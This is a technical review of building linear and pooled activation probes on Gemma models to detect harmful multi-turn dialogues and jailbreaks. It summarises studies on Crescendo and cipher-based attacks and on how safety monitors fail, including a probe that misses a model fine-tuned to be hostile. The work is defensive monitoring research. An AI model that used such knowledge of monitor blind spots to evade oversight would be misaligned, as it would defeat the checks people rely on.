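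The harmfulness directions were also only weakly similar to the attack-outcome direction, which separated its own two classes less consistently. Husieva and Alvarez use attack outcome as a rough stand-in for refusal. They label an attack successful if the final reply scores at least 0.5 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, so the label describes the end of the dialogue, not whether the model refused at any particular turn. The weak similarity suggests that a model can comply even when its hidden states mark the dialogue as harmful. An operator who wants to predict whether Gemma will comply should train a separate probe on compliance labels.

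### Harmless history also moves the hidden states

A longer history can shift Gemma's hidden states even when nothing in it relates to harm. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave AI agents 400 harmful requests after 0 to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance or listing files. Gemma 4 E4B acted safely on 61.8% of the requests when they came first and on 75.0% when they came after 20 tasks. For Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the rate rose from 82.9% to 91.8%.

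The researchers also recorded hidden states at the first token of each reply. A linear boundary separated safe from unsafe behaviour with an accuracy above 0.9 across models, and the hidden states for the same harmful requests moved towards the safe side as the number of earlier tasks grew. The chat markers alone did not account for the change in behaviour. When the user and assistant messages in 20 earlier turns were empty, the safety rate rose by 2 points for E4B and did not change for 26B-A4B.

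The boundary separates the agent's actions, not the user's requests, so these results don't establish that a harm probe would lose accuracy. But they are a good reason to vary the position of harmful requests in the training data. If they all come at turn 2, the probe may work poorly on a request at turn 20.

### Why more history helped one detector and hurt another

Two studies that did not use hidden states tested the same choice, with opposite results.

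Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, fine-tuned a sentence-embedding model to separate the embeddings of harmful and harmless texts. They clustered the training embeddings and classified each new text by whether the nearest cluster centre was harmful or harmless. They replayed 896 sequences of user turns from a dataset in which attackers hide words with a substitution cipher and spread the instructions over several turns. The detector flagged a whole conversation if it flagged any turn.

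When the detector read only the current turn, it flagged 51.22% of harmless conversations and missed 6.34% of harmful ones. When it read all user turns so far, the false positive rate fell to 21.95% and the false negative rate to 4.23%. Among completely harmless conversations, the false positive rate fell from about 29% to zero. The remaining false alarms all came from conversations that use harmful or toxic words for a harmless purpose, where the rate fell from 75% to 45%.

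Those figures come from the last of six versions of the encoder. The first version flagged every conversation, with or without history. In each of the five later versions, history lowered the false positive rate, though by varying amounts, and the false negative rate rose in two of them.

Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues found the reverse on Llama 3.1 8B. Their detector pairs the user's text with a compliant opening ("Sure") and computes the gradient, which is how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. It then measures how closely this gradient matches the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. The detector scores a sliding window of user turns, and the conversation gets the score of its highest-scoring window. On human-written attacks and real WildChat conversations, AUROC was 0.810 with one turn per window, 0.787 with two, 0.761 with three and 0.736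 with seven. Scoring the whole history once gave 0.738.

More history did not help with long conversations either. For those with at least seven user turns, AUROC was 0.862 with single turns and 0.741 with the full history. On successful Crescendo attacks, single turns did no better than chance, and three-turn windows gave an AUROC of 0.31, meaning the detector usually scored the attacks as less harmful than ordinary conversations.

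| | Husieva and Alvarez | Qiu and Li | Sheta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector uses | Hidden state at one token | Vector for the whole text | Gradient over the whole text |
| Model | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned MPNet encoder | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| History contains | User and assistant turns | User turns only | User turns only |
| Detector set up on | Final turns of dialogues (best direction) | Complete prompts | Single unsafe prompts |
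| Effect of full history | AUROC generally rose | False positives fell from 51.22% to 21.95% | AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.738 on Llama |

The way each detector handles extra text explains part of the difference. A model applies the same weights at every token, so the gradient for a weight adds up contributions from the whole input. Harmless turns add contributions unrelated to the harmful request, which Sheta and colleagues call dilution. A probe that reads the hidden state at a single token can avoid some of this dilution, because attention can draw heavily on a few earlier tokens and largely ignore the rest. However, Gemma's attention may not select the turns that matter for harm.

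The data also suited different amounts of dialogue. Qiu and Li set up their detector and its threshold on complete prompts, then tested it on the same kind of attack split across turns. A single turn of a cipher is a fragment unlike those prompts, and adding the earlier turns makes it look more like a complete prompt. In the human-written attacks, a single turn may be openly harmful, like the single prompts that produced the reference gradient Sheta and colleagues used.

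A mismatch with the reference does not fully explain their result. In a small pilot with 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, they built the reference from multi-turn attacks instead, and AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.751. The drop means little with so few conversations, but there was no sign of an improvement.

The result also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, using the full history gave a slightly higher AUROC than using single turns (0.591 versus 0.561). Both values are close to chance and their confidence intervals overlap, so I would treat this as a failure of the method on Qwen rather than as evidence that the history helps.

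Neither Qiu and Li nor Sheta and colleagues included the assistant's replies. In a gradual attack, the user's messages may stay polite while the assistant supplies the harmful content, so a detector that reads only user turns misses the clearest evidence. None of the three studies compared the full dialogue with the same dialogue without the assistant's replies. A practitioner can run that comparison on Gemma with existing data to see how much of the benefit of dialogue history comes from the replies.

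### The last content token, the end-of-turn marker or the assistant header

Even when Gemma reads the full history, the practitioner must choose which token's hidden state to use. The last content token is often a full stop or a question mark. The end-of-turn marker follows it and is identical in every turn, so differences between its vectors come from the text before it. The assistant header comes next, just before the reply.

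Husieva and Alvarez took their two token positions from Zhao and colleagues' earlier work on single prompts. There, hidden states at the last content token grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, and those at the end-of-turn marker by whether the model would refuse. That would favour the last content token for detecting harm. However, Husieva and Alvarez used harm labels at one position and attack-outcome labels at the other, so their results do not show which token works better for a given task. Their abstract also describes the growing separation between harmful and harmless dialogues as occurring at the end-of-turn marker, but according to their methods section, they computed the harmfulness directions at the last content token.

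In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) compared token positions using the same labels. They took single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, stopped each reply every 25 tokens, and recorded the hidden state of the last generated token. At each stop they also inserted the assistant header, as if a new reply were about to start, and recorded the hidden state of a token inside it, which for Gemma 2 was the word "model". A logistic regression trained on the header token reached more than 99.5% validation accuracy across several model families, including Gemma, and consistently beat one trained on the last generated token.

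They also tried other inserted tokens on Llama 3.1 8B. The word "assistant", which fills the same place as "model" in Gemma's header, often did best. The end-of-turn marker did much better than an ordinary newline, so inserting a special token can help even without a full header.

Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training explains the advantage. Models learn to refuse at the start of a reply, directly after the header, so information about harm may gather there. In one harmful example they examined on Gemma 2, features associated with refusal were almost inactive during the harmful text but strongly active at the inserted header. One example can only illustrate the idea, and the tool they used to find these features came from the base version of Gemma 2, not the chat version.

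The results for Gemma 2 9B suggest that the header vector reflects more than refusal. If it reflected only refusal, a probe on it would flag harmless prompts that Gemma refuses by mistake. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, Gemma refused 14.0%, while the probe flagged only 0.4%. When the researchers supplied the first 500 tokens of a harmful reply, the probe flagged 99.7% to 100% of cases on four datasets. Running the probe every 25 tokens also cut the success rate of four kinds of single-prompt attack on Gemma from above 50% to 2%.

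The near-perfect validation accuracy deserves more caution, because all the harmful replies in the training data came from a GPT model that the researchers had deliberately made unsafe, while the harmless replies came from other collections. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising the writer. This shortcut was available at both token positions, so it does not by itself explain why the header worked better. The low rate of false alarms on text that Gemma wrote and the results on the four attacks are better evidence, because the classifier could not rely on the source of the text in the same way in those tests.

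The last content token may also work better than the comparison suggests. Zhang and colleagues stopped replies every 25 tokens, often mid-sentence, where the hidden state has to help predict the next word. A probe that runs after each finished turn reads a token at a natural end point, so the header's advantage may be smaller there. Their experiments did not test this on full dialogues.

In multi-turn data, reading the assistant header takes a little extra work after an assistant turn. After a user turn, the transcript already contains the assistant header, so the single pass includes its hidden state. After an assistant turn, the transcript continues with a user header instead, so the practitioner saves Gemma's intermediate results up to that point, runs the few assistant header tokens on a copy and discards the copy. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds for such a check on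 an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with nearly 500 milliseconds for a guard model of the same size that had to read a 10,000-token reply from the start.

The position just before the reply may not hold everything the model has inferred from the dialogue. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states at that position in 28 synthetic dialogues of 12 turns. The probes had to identify which of four levels of expertise the other speaker had, which the dialogues never stated. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 in layer 8 of 80 and fell almost to chance (0.25) by layer 40. The study is small and does not concern harm, but it shows that a probe can miss information at a sensible token if it reads the wrong layer.

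For Gemma, the way to choose a token position that takes the least compute is to save all three vectors for every turn during the same pass. For an eight-turn dialogue, these vectors take up about 250 KB per layer on Gemma 3 4B. The practitioner can then train one probe per position, compare the probes on the validation set, and run only the best one on the test set.

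## Choosing layers and the form of the features

Practitioners can choose the layer as they choose the token position, by training one probe per layer and comparing the probes on validation data. This is worth doing on Gemma instead of defaulting to the last layer. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, trained probes on single prompts from seven safety benchmarks. Using the best layer instead of the last one raised AUROC from 0.935 to 0.949, averaged over Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. On the six Llama and Qwen models they tested, the same change raised AUROC by at most 0.005.

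### Sweeping the layers

A sweep starts from vectors saved at every layer, or at every third or fourth layer if disk space is short. The code splits the training dialogues into five folds and keeps all dialogues with the same goal in one fold. For each layer, it fits a probe on four folds, computes AUROC on the fifth, repeats this until each fold has been held out once, and averages the five values. The practitioner uses these averages to pick a layer, refits the probe at that layer on all the training dialogues, and only then runs it on the test set.

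*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep of this kind over 32 layers, which keeps the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. The sweep saves time by using a mass-mean probe, whose direction is the difference between the two class averages. Logistic regression needs an iterative fit for every layer and fold, which comes to 170 fits on Gemma 3 4B. The two kinds of probe may perform best at different layers, so anyone planning to deploy logistic regression should test it on the best few layers before choosing one.

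Small differences in AUROC between layers are often noise. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless validation dialogues and a true AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.02. The difference between two layers usually has a smaller standard error, because every layer is scored on the same dialogues, but a lead of 0.005 is still a poor reason to prefer layer 23 to layer 22. When several layers perform equally well, the earliest needs the least compute, because a practitioner who uses Gemma only to extract hidden states can skip the layers above it. Stopping after layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B (counting from 0) skips 16 of the 34 layers.

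The sweep should use multi-turn data, even though single prompts are easier to find. Only the global layers of Gemma 3 attend to the whole context, and on the 4B model these are layers 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29. A layer that does well on short prompts may come too early in the model to contain much information from distant turns. This is an inference from the model's design, not a measured effect.

### Why the middle of the model is a good starting point

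Practitioners often start with layers between the middle of the model and about 85% of the way through. The usual explanation is that early layers mostly represent words and phrases, while the last layers mainly help predict the next token.

Evidence from Gemma broadly fits this. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared an early, a middle and a late layer of Gemma 2 on jailbreak prompts, harmful prompts and toxic texts. The middle layers (12 in the 2B model and 20 in the 9B models) usually gave slightly higher F1 scores. The classifiers used sparse-autoencoder features, so the result is only indirect evidence about raw hidden states.

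Probes on late layers can also fail. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) applies a probe for hostile intent to Gemma 3 4B and to two versions fine-tuned to be hostile. In layers 17 to 24, the probe flagged the first hostile version 100% of the time, the second 0%, and the aligned base model 38%. In layers 25 to 33, it flagged the base model 100% of the time and the first hostile version only 78%. Moving the threshold would not have fixed this, because the probe scored the base model as more hostile on average than the first hostile version. The probe was meant to detect the model's own intent, so these layers may still work for detecting harm in a dialogue.

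Probes on early layers can detect topic instead of harm, which matters for hard negatives. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares probes at layers 8 and 16 on single prompts. The layer-16 probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.643 for the layer-8 probe. But the layer-8 probe reached 0.866 when separating two collections of harmless prompts, so it was largely detecting topic. Husieva and Alvarez also found that directions learned from single prompts were less reliable in early layers.

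None of this determines the best layer in advance. For dialogue data, the monitor in *AERIC* uses the eighth layer from the end, which is the 35th of 42 on Gemma 4 E4B. Okamoto and Sarti's probes for a speaker's expertise performed best near the start of Llama 3.3 70B. A reasonable first sweep on Gemma 3 4B would test layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, which are roughly the depths at which McDougall and colleagues placed some of their autoencoders. The next step would be to test the layers around the best of these.

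### Using several layers at once

Different layers hold partly different information, so using several may work better than using one. The most direct way to combine layers is to concatenate their vectors. For example, concatenating the vectors from layers 11, 17 and 23 gives a single vector of 7,680 numbers, and the probe has to learn three times as many weights as it would for one layer.

Stacking needs far fewer weights at the final step. The practitioner trains a separate probe at each layer and then trains a second classifier on their scores s₁, …, s_L:

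final score = sigmoid(v₁s₁ + … + v_Ls_L + c)

On Gemma 3 4B, the second classifier has 34 weights, one per layer, and a constant. It should learn from the scores each probe gives to dialogues outside that probe's training folds. A probe with 2,560 weights can fit a small training set perfectly, and if the probes at every layer do, the second classifier can't learn from their training scores which layers generalise.

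Sim and Park stacked two kinds of score, one from logistic regression and one giving the hidden state's position along the difference between the two class means. They also built Geometry-Lite, which replaces the list of scores with summaries. For example, a prompt might score 0.4, −0.2, −0.9, −1.1 and −0.8 at five layers, where negative means unsafe. The summaries would include the final score (−0.8), the lowest score (−1.1) and the share of layers on the unsafe side (four fifths). Geometry-Lite uses 13 summaries for each of three kinds of score, based on logistic regression, distance to the class means and distance to the nearest training examples.

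The table shows their results averaged over Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B. The last column gives the results for probes trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh.

| Method | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | Harmful prompts caught at a 5% false positive rate | AUROC, unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.949 | 73% | 0.848 |
| Stacked logistic scores | 0.958 | 78% | 0.899 |
| Stacked class-mean scores | 0.928 | 60% | 0.904 |
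| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 76% | 0.903 |

Stacking logistic scores helped a little on familiar benchmarks and considerably more on unseen ones, but the advantage disappeared at a very strict threshold. On the three hardest benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 1%, the best single layer of Gemma 2 27B caught 26% of harmful prompts, while stacked logistic scores caught 15%. The figures were 27% and 21% for the 2B model, and 16% and 17% for the 9B model. These results come from only three random splits and vary a lot between them, but they are reason to doubt that more layers will help an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

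The class-mean scores did worst on familiar benchmarks and best on unseen ones. Their lead was largest on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, where they reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 on the three Gemma models, compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the best single layer. Sim and Park attribute this to logistic regression fitting a sharper boundary to the training benchmarks, with much of that sharpness failing to transfer. Their comparison changes both the kind of score and the number of layers, so it doesn't show how a class-mean probe on one well-chosen layer would have done.

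There is little reason to model how a prompt's score changes from layer to layer. Across all nine models, summaries of how far and how consistently the scores lay on the unsafe side had an AUROC of 0.954 alone, compared with 0.955 for all 39 summaries. Summaries of movement towards the unsafe side had an AUROC of 0.900. On familiar benchmarks, a recurrent network trained on the changes between successive hidden states did no better on Gemma than the best single layer. On unseen benchmarks, it averaged 0.901, well above the single layer's 0.848 but no better than the simpler stacked scores.

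### Distances to class prototypes

Another way to score a layer is to compare its hidden state with a prototype of each class, meaning the average hidden state of the harmful or harmless training examples. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, measure the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the prototype and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the hidden states vary in each direction and which numbers vary together. Dividing by this variation keeps directions with large variation from dominating the distance. If hidden states typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 1 along another, a gap of 3 adds little to the distance in the first direction and a lot in the second, whereas Euclidean distance would treat the two gaps as equal.

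Chrabąszcz and colleagues turn the distances at each layer into a probability of harm and combine the layers with learned weights. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, so the method also selects layers. The formula as printed gives the more distant class the higher probability, so an implementation needs a minus sign in front of the distances.

They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of them Gemma, on single prompts from eight datasets. Using a weighted set of layers instead of the last layer raised the average F1 from 86.3 to 88.3 on Llama, from 84.2 to 87.6 on Mistral, from 89.4 to 90.2 on OLMo 2 and from 85.4 to 86.0 on Qwen3. Replacing Euclidean with Mahalanobis distance at the last layer had made a bigger difference, of 5.8 to 10.4 points. Some of the gain from extra layers may come from no longer relying on the last layer, which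 Sim and Park found to be a weak choice on Gemma.

A small subset of layers consistently beat both a single layer and the full set, but the selected layers differed between models. The weights concentrated in the middle layers on Mistral and in the last layers on OLMo 2, so a practitioner who switches to another Gemma generation should repeat the layer sweep.

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe at every layer and keep only the hidden-state values that contribute most to each probe. They then combine the layers, weighting each by how well its probe performs. They mainly compare their method with guard models, and that comparison doesn't show how much the extra layers contribute.

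### Standardisation and too many dimensions

Lieberum and colleagues report that the typical size of hidden states in Gemma 2 varies by several orders of magnitude between layers and between locations within a layer. This matters because most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights. An input with small values needs a large weight to affect the score, so the penalty reduces its influence, however informative it is.

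Standardisation puts the inputs on a common scale. For each number in the hidden state, the practitioner subtracts its mean m and divides by its standard deviation s:

z = (h − m) / s

The values of m and s must come from the training folds alone and stay fixed afterwards. They add no work at run time, because a probe on z with weights w and bias b gives the same output as a probe on h with weights w/s and bias b − Σ(wm/s). Each layer and token position needs its own m and s. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the opening user markers from one set of autoencoders partly because the vectors for those tokens have much larger norms than the rest.

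Using too many inputs can hurt a probe more than scaling them badly. A linear probe can fit any set of labels, including random ones, if the training vectors are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more vectors than dimensions. Perfect training accuracy is then not evidence that the probe detects harm. A probe on one layer of Gemma 3 4B can memorise up to 2,560 examples in this way, and a probe on ten concatenated layers can memorise up to 25,600.

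Counting turns instead of dialogues overstates the amount of independent training data. Ten thousand dialogues of eight turns give 80,000 vectors, but neighbouring turns are similar, and so are dialogues with the same goal. If the dialogues cover only 200 goals, the probe has much less varied data to learn from than 80,000 independent vectors would provide.

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of inputs. It finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the training vectors vary along them, and replaces each vector with its positions along the first few. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) joined Gemma 2 9B's hidden states at three token positions into 10,752 numbers and used PCA to reduce them to 128 before training probes. The probes classified how the model used its written reasoning rather than detecting harm.

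PCA does not use the labels, which is its main weakness here. In a diverse set of dialogues, most of the variation may come from topic, language and length. Harm may lie along a direction with little variation, which PCA would then discard. The number of components is therefore another setting to choose on validation data, with the uncompressed vector as one of the options. PCA must also be fitted on the training folds only.

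A Mahalanobis classifier is also limited by the shortage of data. For 2,560 dimensions, the covariance matrix has about 3.3 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate without constraints from a few thousand dialogues. Chrabąszcz and colleagues share one matrix between the two classes and use an estimator designed for this situation, which gave competitive results from as few as 1,000 training prompts. A multi-turn classifier may need more examples, since harm can build up in many ways.

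### How much disk space the vectors need

A hidden state from Gemma 3 4B holds 2,560 numbers, so at two bytes a number it takes 5,120 bytes. For 10,000 dialogues of eight turns:

| What the practitioner saves | Vectors per layer | One layer | All 34 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per turn | 80,000 | 410 MB | 13.9 GB |
| Every token, at 300 tokens per turn | 24 million | 123 GB | 4.2 TB |

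One vector per turn from every layer fits on a laptop, so comparing all the layers takes little compute once Gemma has processed the dialogues. Saving a vector for every token is practical only for a few layers. Saving three token positions per turn triples the storage in the first row. Gemma 4 E4B has the same width, so it needs the same space per layer. Its 42 layers take 17.2 GB with one vector per turn.

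A practitioner who needs hidden states for every token can first compare layers using one vector per turn, then save the hidden states of all tokens at the best two or three layers. Keeping more than one layer makes sense because the layer that works best for a single token may not work best for an average over many.

Storing vectors is usually better than recomputing them if they will be used repeatedly. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 100 TiB of Gemma 2 9B activations for a single layer and location. They calculated that keeping such data for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating it again.

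### Sparse-autoencoder features

Instead of giving the probe raw hidden states, a practitioner can first pass them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE turns a hidden state h into a much longer vector f(h), in which nearly every number is zero:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a learned matrix with one row per feature, and b_enc is a list of constants. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma 2, σ keeps a feature's value if it exceeds that feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. For example, values of 0.9, 0.3 and 2.1 with thresholds of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 become 0.9, 0 and 0.

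A second matrix rebuilds an approximation of h from the active features. Training uses ordinary text without harm labels and penalises both reconstruction error and the number of active features. Many of the features each respond to one recognisable concept, so a person can look up what a probe relies on.

The features are computed from h alone, so they can't add information about the dialogue, and the reconstruction error means that some is lost. Any benefit has to come from how they represent the information. If one feature responds to threats, a probe can pick it out with few labelled examples. The thresholds also let a linear probe on the features draw a nonlinear boundary in the space of hidden states.

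Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. Each SAE has between about 16,000 and one million features. Gemma Scope 2, from McDougall and colleagues, covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Neither collection includes Gemma 4.

Sparse features can also save disk space. If 100 of 16,384 features are active at a token, storing the index and value of each takes about 400 bytes, compared with 5,120 for the raw vector. The 24 million tokens in the table above would then need about 10 GB per layer. However, the practitioner can't recover the exact hidden states from the features.

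### Do SAE features work better than raw hidden states?

Gallifant and colleagues report the most favourable results for SAE features on Gemma. They trained logistic regressions on SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B, using jailbreak prompts, harmful prompts and toxic texts in five languages. The features often did better than both raw hidden states and word counts, with F1 scores above 0.8. A classifier trained and tested on English toxic texts could exceed 0.99.

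In their comparison, Gallifant and colleagues summed the SAE features over all tokens of a text, but their raw baseline used only the hidden state at the last token. This favoured the SAE for a reason unrelated to sparsity. A toxic word in the middle of a text contributes directly to the sum, but it affects the last hidden state only if attention has carried information about it there. A fair test would average the raw hidden states over the same tokens.

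Mallagundla and Patel ran a closer comparison with TopicScope, their system for labelling each token of a single exchange by topic, using Gemma 3 1B and 4B. TopicScope takes hidden states from the last ten layers and feeds either these or their SAE features to one of three kinds of small neural network: a recurrent network (GRU), a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) or a transformer. The table shows their results on the 4B model, with scores and sizes listed in the order GRU, ConvNeXt, transformer. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged equally over the topics.

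| Input | Numbers per token | Macro-F1 (%) | Detector parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | 25,600 | 96.3, 97.5, 94.9 | 20.7, 9.7, 7.6 |
| SAE: 150 features per layer, chosen with the topic labels | 1,500 | 96.4, 95.5, 95.0 | 2.1, 3.6, 1.4 |
| SAE: the 150 strongest features at each token | about 54,000 | 92.4, 97.1, 94.0 | 42.5, 17.0, 14.9 |

Raw hidden states matched the SAE features in accuracy, including on the 1B model, where the best SAE input led by at most 0.6 points. The SAE's benefit was that it made the detector smaller, but only when it used the same set of features for every token. Selecting the strongest features separately at each token produced the largest detectors.

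Even that saving is partly offset, because anyone who runs a fixed set of SAE features on Gemma 3 4B must also load the encoder rows that produce them, which adds 3.8 million parameters. This brings the transformer's total to 5.2 million, compared with 7.6 million for raw hidden states. Mallagundla and Patel did not try shrinking the raw vectors, for example with PCA, which might have given a similar saving. The saving matters little for a linear probe, because its 25,600 weights take up almost no memory.

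The method of choosing features made more difference than the use of an SAE. When Mallagundla and Patel kept the features with the largest total activation, the recurrent network on the 4B model scored 87.4%. It scored 96.4% when they kept the features whose averages differed most between topics, relative to their spread within a topic. A practitioner can apply this second rule to harmful and harmless dialogues, provided they select the features using only training data.

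TopicScope's arithmetic on detector size also applies to harm detection, and its results give a reason not to rely on one layer. In the detector that scored 87.4%, zeroing layer 29 lowered the overlap between predicted and true topics by 32.5 points. In the detector that scored 96.4%, zeroing any one layer lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The accuracy figures don't apply to harm detection, because a harmful dialogue and its hard negative may share nearly all their words, while billing and legal questions use different ones. TopicScope's task also didn't require combining evidence across turns.

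Other studies found no gain from SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted test data. According to Mallagundla and Patel, SAE features did not consistently improve on the baselines in any of these conditions, even with scarce data, where they might have been expected to help most. Mallagundla and Patel also cite a 2025 report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes several creators of Gemma Scope, found that SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar data. However, they also cite a system at Rakuten in which SAE probes trained on synthetic data were better than other probes at finding personal information in real traffic.

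Raw hidden states are the better choice for a first harm classifier on Gemma, because they need no extra model and SAE features are no more accurate in the fairest comparisons. SAE features are more useful afterwards, for finding out what a probe has learned. If the features that raise the probe's score respond to an attack program's stock phrases rather than to harmful content, the training data has a flaw that the developer could not have found from the AUROC.

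### Base or instruction-tuned, small or large

Gemma comes in base versions, trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned versions, also trained to follow requests and refuse some. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared both types in four models other than Gemma. Base models did adequately on prompts like those in training but generalised less well to other datasets. On Gemma 2 9B, Gallifant and colleagues got average F1 scores above 0.85 with both versions, so the difference may be small for that model. The instruction-tuned version is still the natural choice for dialogues because it was trained with the chat template.

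Most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the base models. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether these SAEs also work on the instruction-tuned 9B model by replacing its hidden states with the SAE's reconstruction while it processed its own responses. The model's predictions worsened only slightly more than with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version, but the results for reconstruction error were less favourable. They suggest that instruction tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token predictions. A harm probe might need those features. They leave tests on multi-turn data to future work.

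Using a larger Gemma model improves detection only slightly on single prompts. In Sim and Park's results, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.947 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.950 on 9B and 0.951 on 27B, and 0.877, 0.878 and 0.888 on the three hardest benchmarks. Llama improved more, from 0.926 at 1B to 0.958 at 70B on all benchmarks, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues found steady gains with size across four model families. With SAE features, Gallifant and colleagues also got better results from Gemma 2 9B than from 2B.

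A larger model might help more with long dialogues than with short ones, because the model has to connect details many turns apart before a probe can detect the connection. None of these studies tested this. A practitioner can start with Gemma 3 4B, whose vectors take little compute and storage, and run the 12B model on the same split to see whether the probe classifies hard negatives more accurately.

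## Pooling the tokens of a turn or a long input

A probe on a single token works only if attention has carried the relevant information to that token. Pooling reduces this dependence by combining the vectors or scores of many tokens into a single vector or score. The choice of pooling method matters most when the harmful passage is short and the surrounding text is long, such as when a user pastes a large file with one harmful request in the middle.

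### Formulas for pooling

A turn of n tokens has hidden states h₁, …, hₙ. A linear probe gives token j the score zⱼ = w·hⱼ + b, before any sigmoid. The table adapts formulas from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025).

| Pooling | Score for the turn |
|---|---|
| Last token | zₙ |
| Mean | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n |
| Maximum | max(z₁, …, zₙ) |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ aⱼzⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(zⱼ/φ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ/φ) |
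| Attention-weighted | Σ aⱼzⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ) |
| Rolling window | The highest mean of any T consecutive scores |

Softmax and attention pooling are both weighted averages. In softmax pooling, a token's own score sets its weight. A small temperature φ brings the result close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to the mean. An attention probe computes the weights with a separate learned vector, q, as *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) explains. In the formula above, q determines how much each token counts, and w determines whether it raises or lowers the score. On Gemma 3 4B, q adds 2,560 parameters.

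A practitioner can also pool the vectors first and then score the result. A linear probe gives the same score in either order when pooling with the mean, but can give a different one with the maximum. Suppose two tokens have hidden states (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and the probe has w = (1, 1) and b = 0. Each token scores 1, so the maximum score is 1. Taking the larger value in each position gives (2, 2), a vector that neither token had, which scores 4. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which analyses company reporting, notes that taking the maximum in each position strengthens signals found in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. Scoring the tokens first also has the advantage of giving one score per token, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses to draw heatmaps of a text.

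Changing the pooling can also change the direction the probe learns. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted harm directions to single prompts on four small instruction-tuned models, including a Gemma 3 model. At the same layer, the direction fitted to maximum-pooled vectors was about 73° from the one fitted to the last token. Each direction still gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on vectors pooled the other way. Both kinds of vector therefore contained information about harm, but a practitioner who changes the pooling should refit the probe.

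The pool must also exclude padding and, preferably, the opening turn markers, whose large norms could let a single marker determine the maximum. Pooling only the current turn can still capture the dialogue's history, because that turn's hidden states can reflect earlier turns. Pooling the whole dialogue makes dilution worse. In a dialogue with eight turns of 300 tokens each, a three-token phrase makes up 1% of its turn but 0.125% of the dialogue.

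### Three harmful tokens among 300 harmless ones

Suppose a turn contains 300 harmless tokens, which a probe scores at −2 each, and three consecutive harmful tokens, which it scores at 6 each. The operator flags any turn that scores above 0. The mean is (300 × −2 + 3 × 6) / 303 = −1.92, so mean pooling misses the harmful turn. An entirely harmless turn would have a mean of −2. After the sigmoid, the two means are 0.128 and 0.119. The maximum is 6, or 0.998 after the sigmoid, so max pooling flags the turn.

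The maximum has the opposite weakness. If the probe wrongly gives a single harmless token a score of 6, the maximum is again 6. The table compares the two cases for turns of 303 tokens.

| Pooling | All tokens score −2 | One harmless token scores 6 | Three consecutive harmful tokens score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.00 | −1.97 | −1.92 |
| Maximum | −2.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Softmax-weighted, φ = 1 | −2.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
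| Rolling window of 10 tokens | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.4 |

Only the rolling window classifies both cases correctly here, and this depends on its width. With a window of 20 tokens, the harmful phrase would score −0.8 and the probe would miss it. A window of 10 tokens would also miss the three harmful tokens if they were scattered across the turn.

Softmax weighting works at this length but fails on very long inputs. With 300,000 harmless tokens instead of 300, each gets a tiny weight, but together they outweigh the three harmful tokens and the score falls to −1.8. Attention weighting has the same problem unless the probe has learned to give harmless tokens almost no weight.

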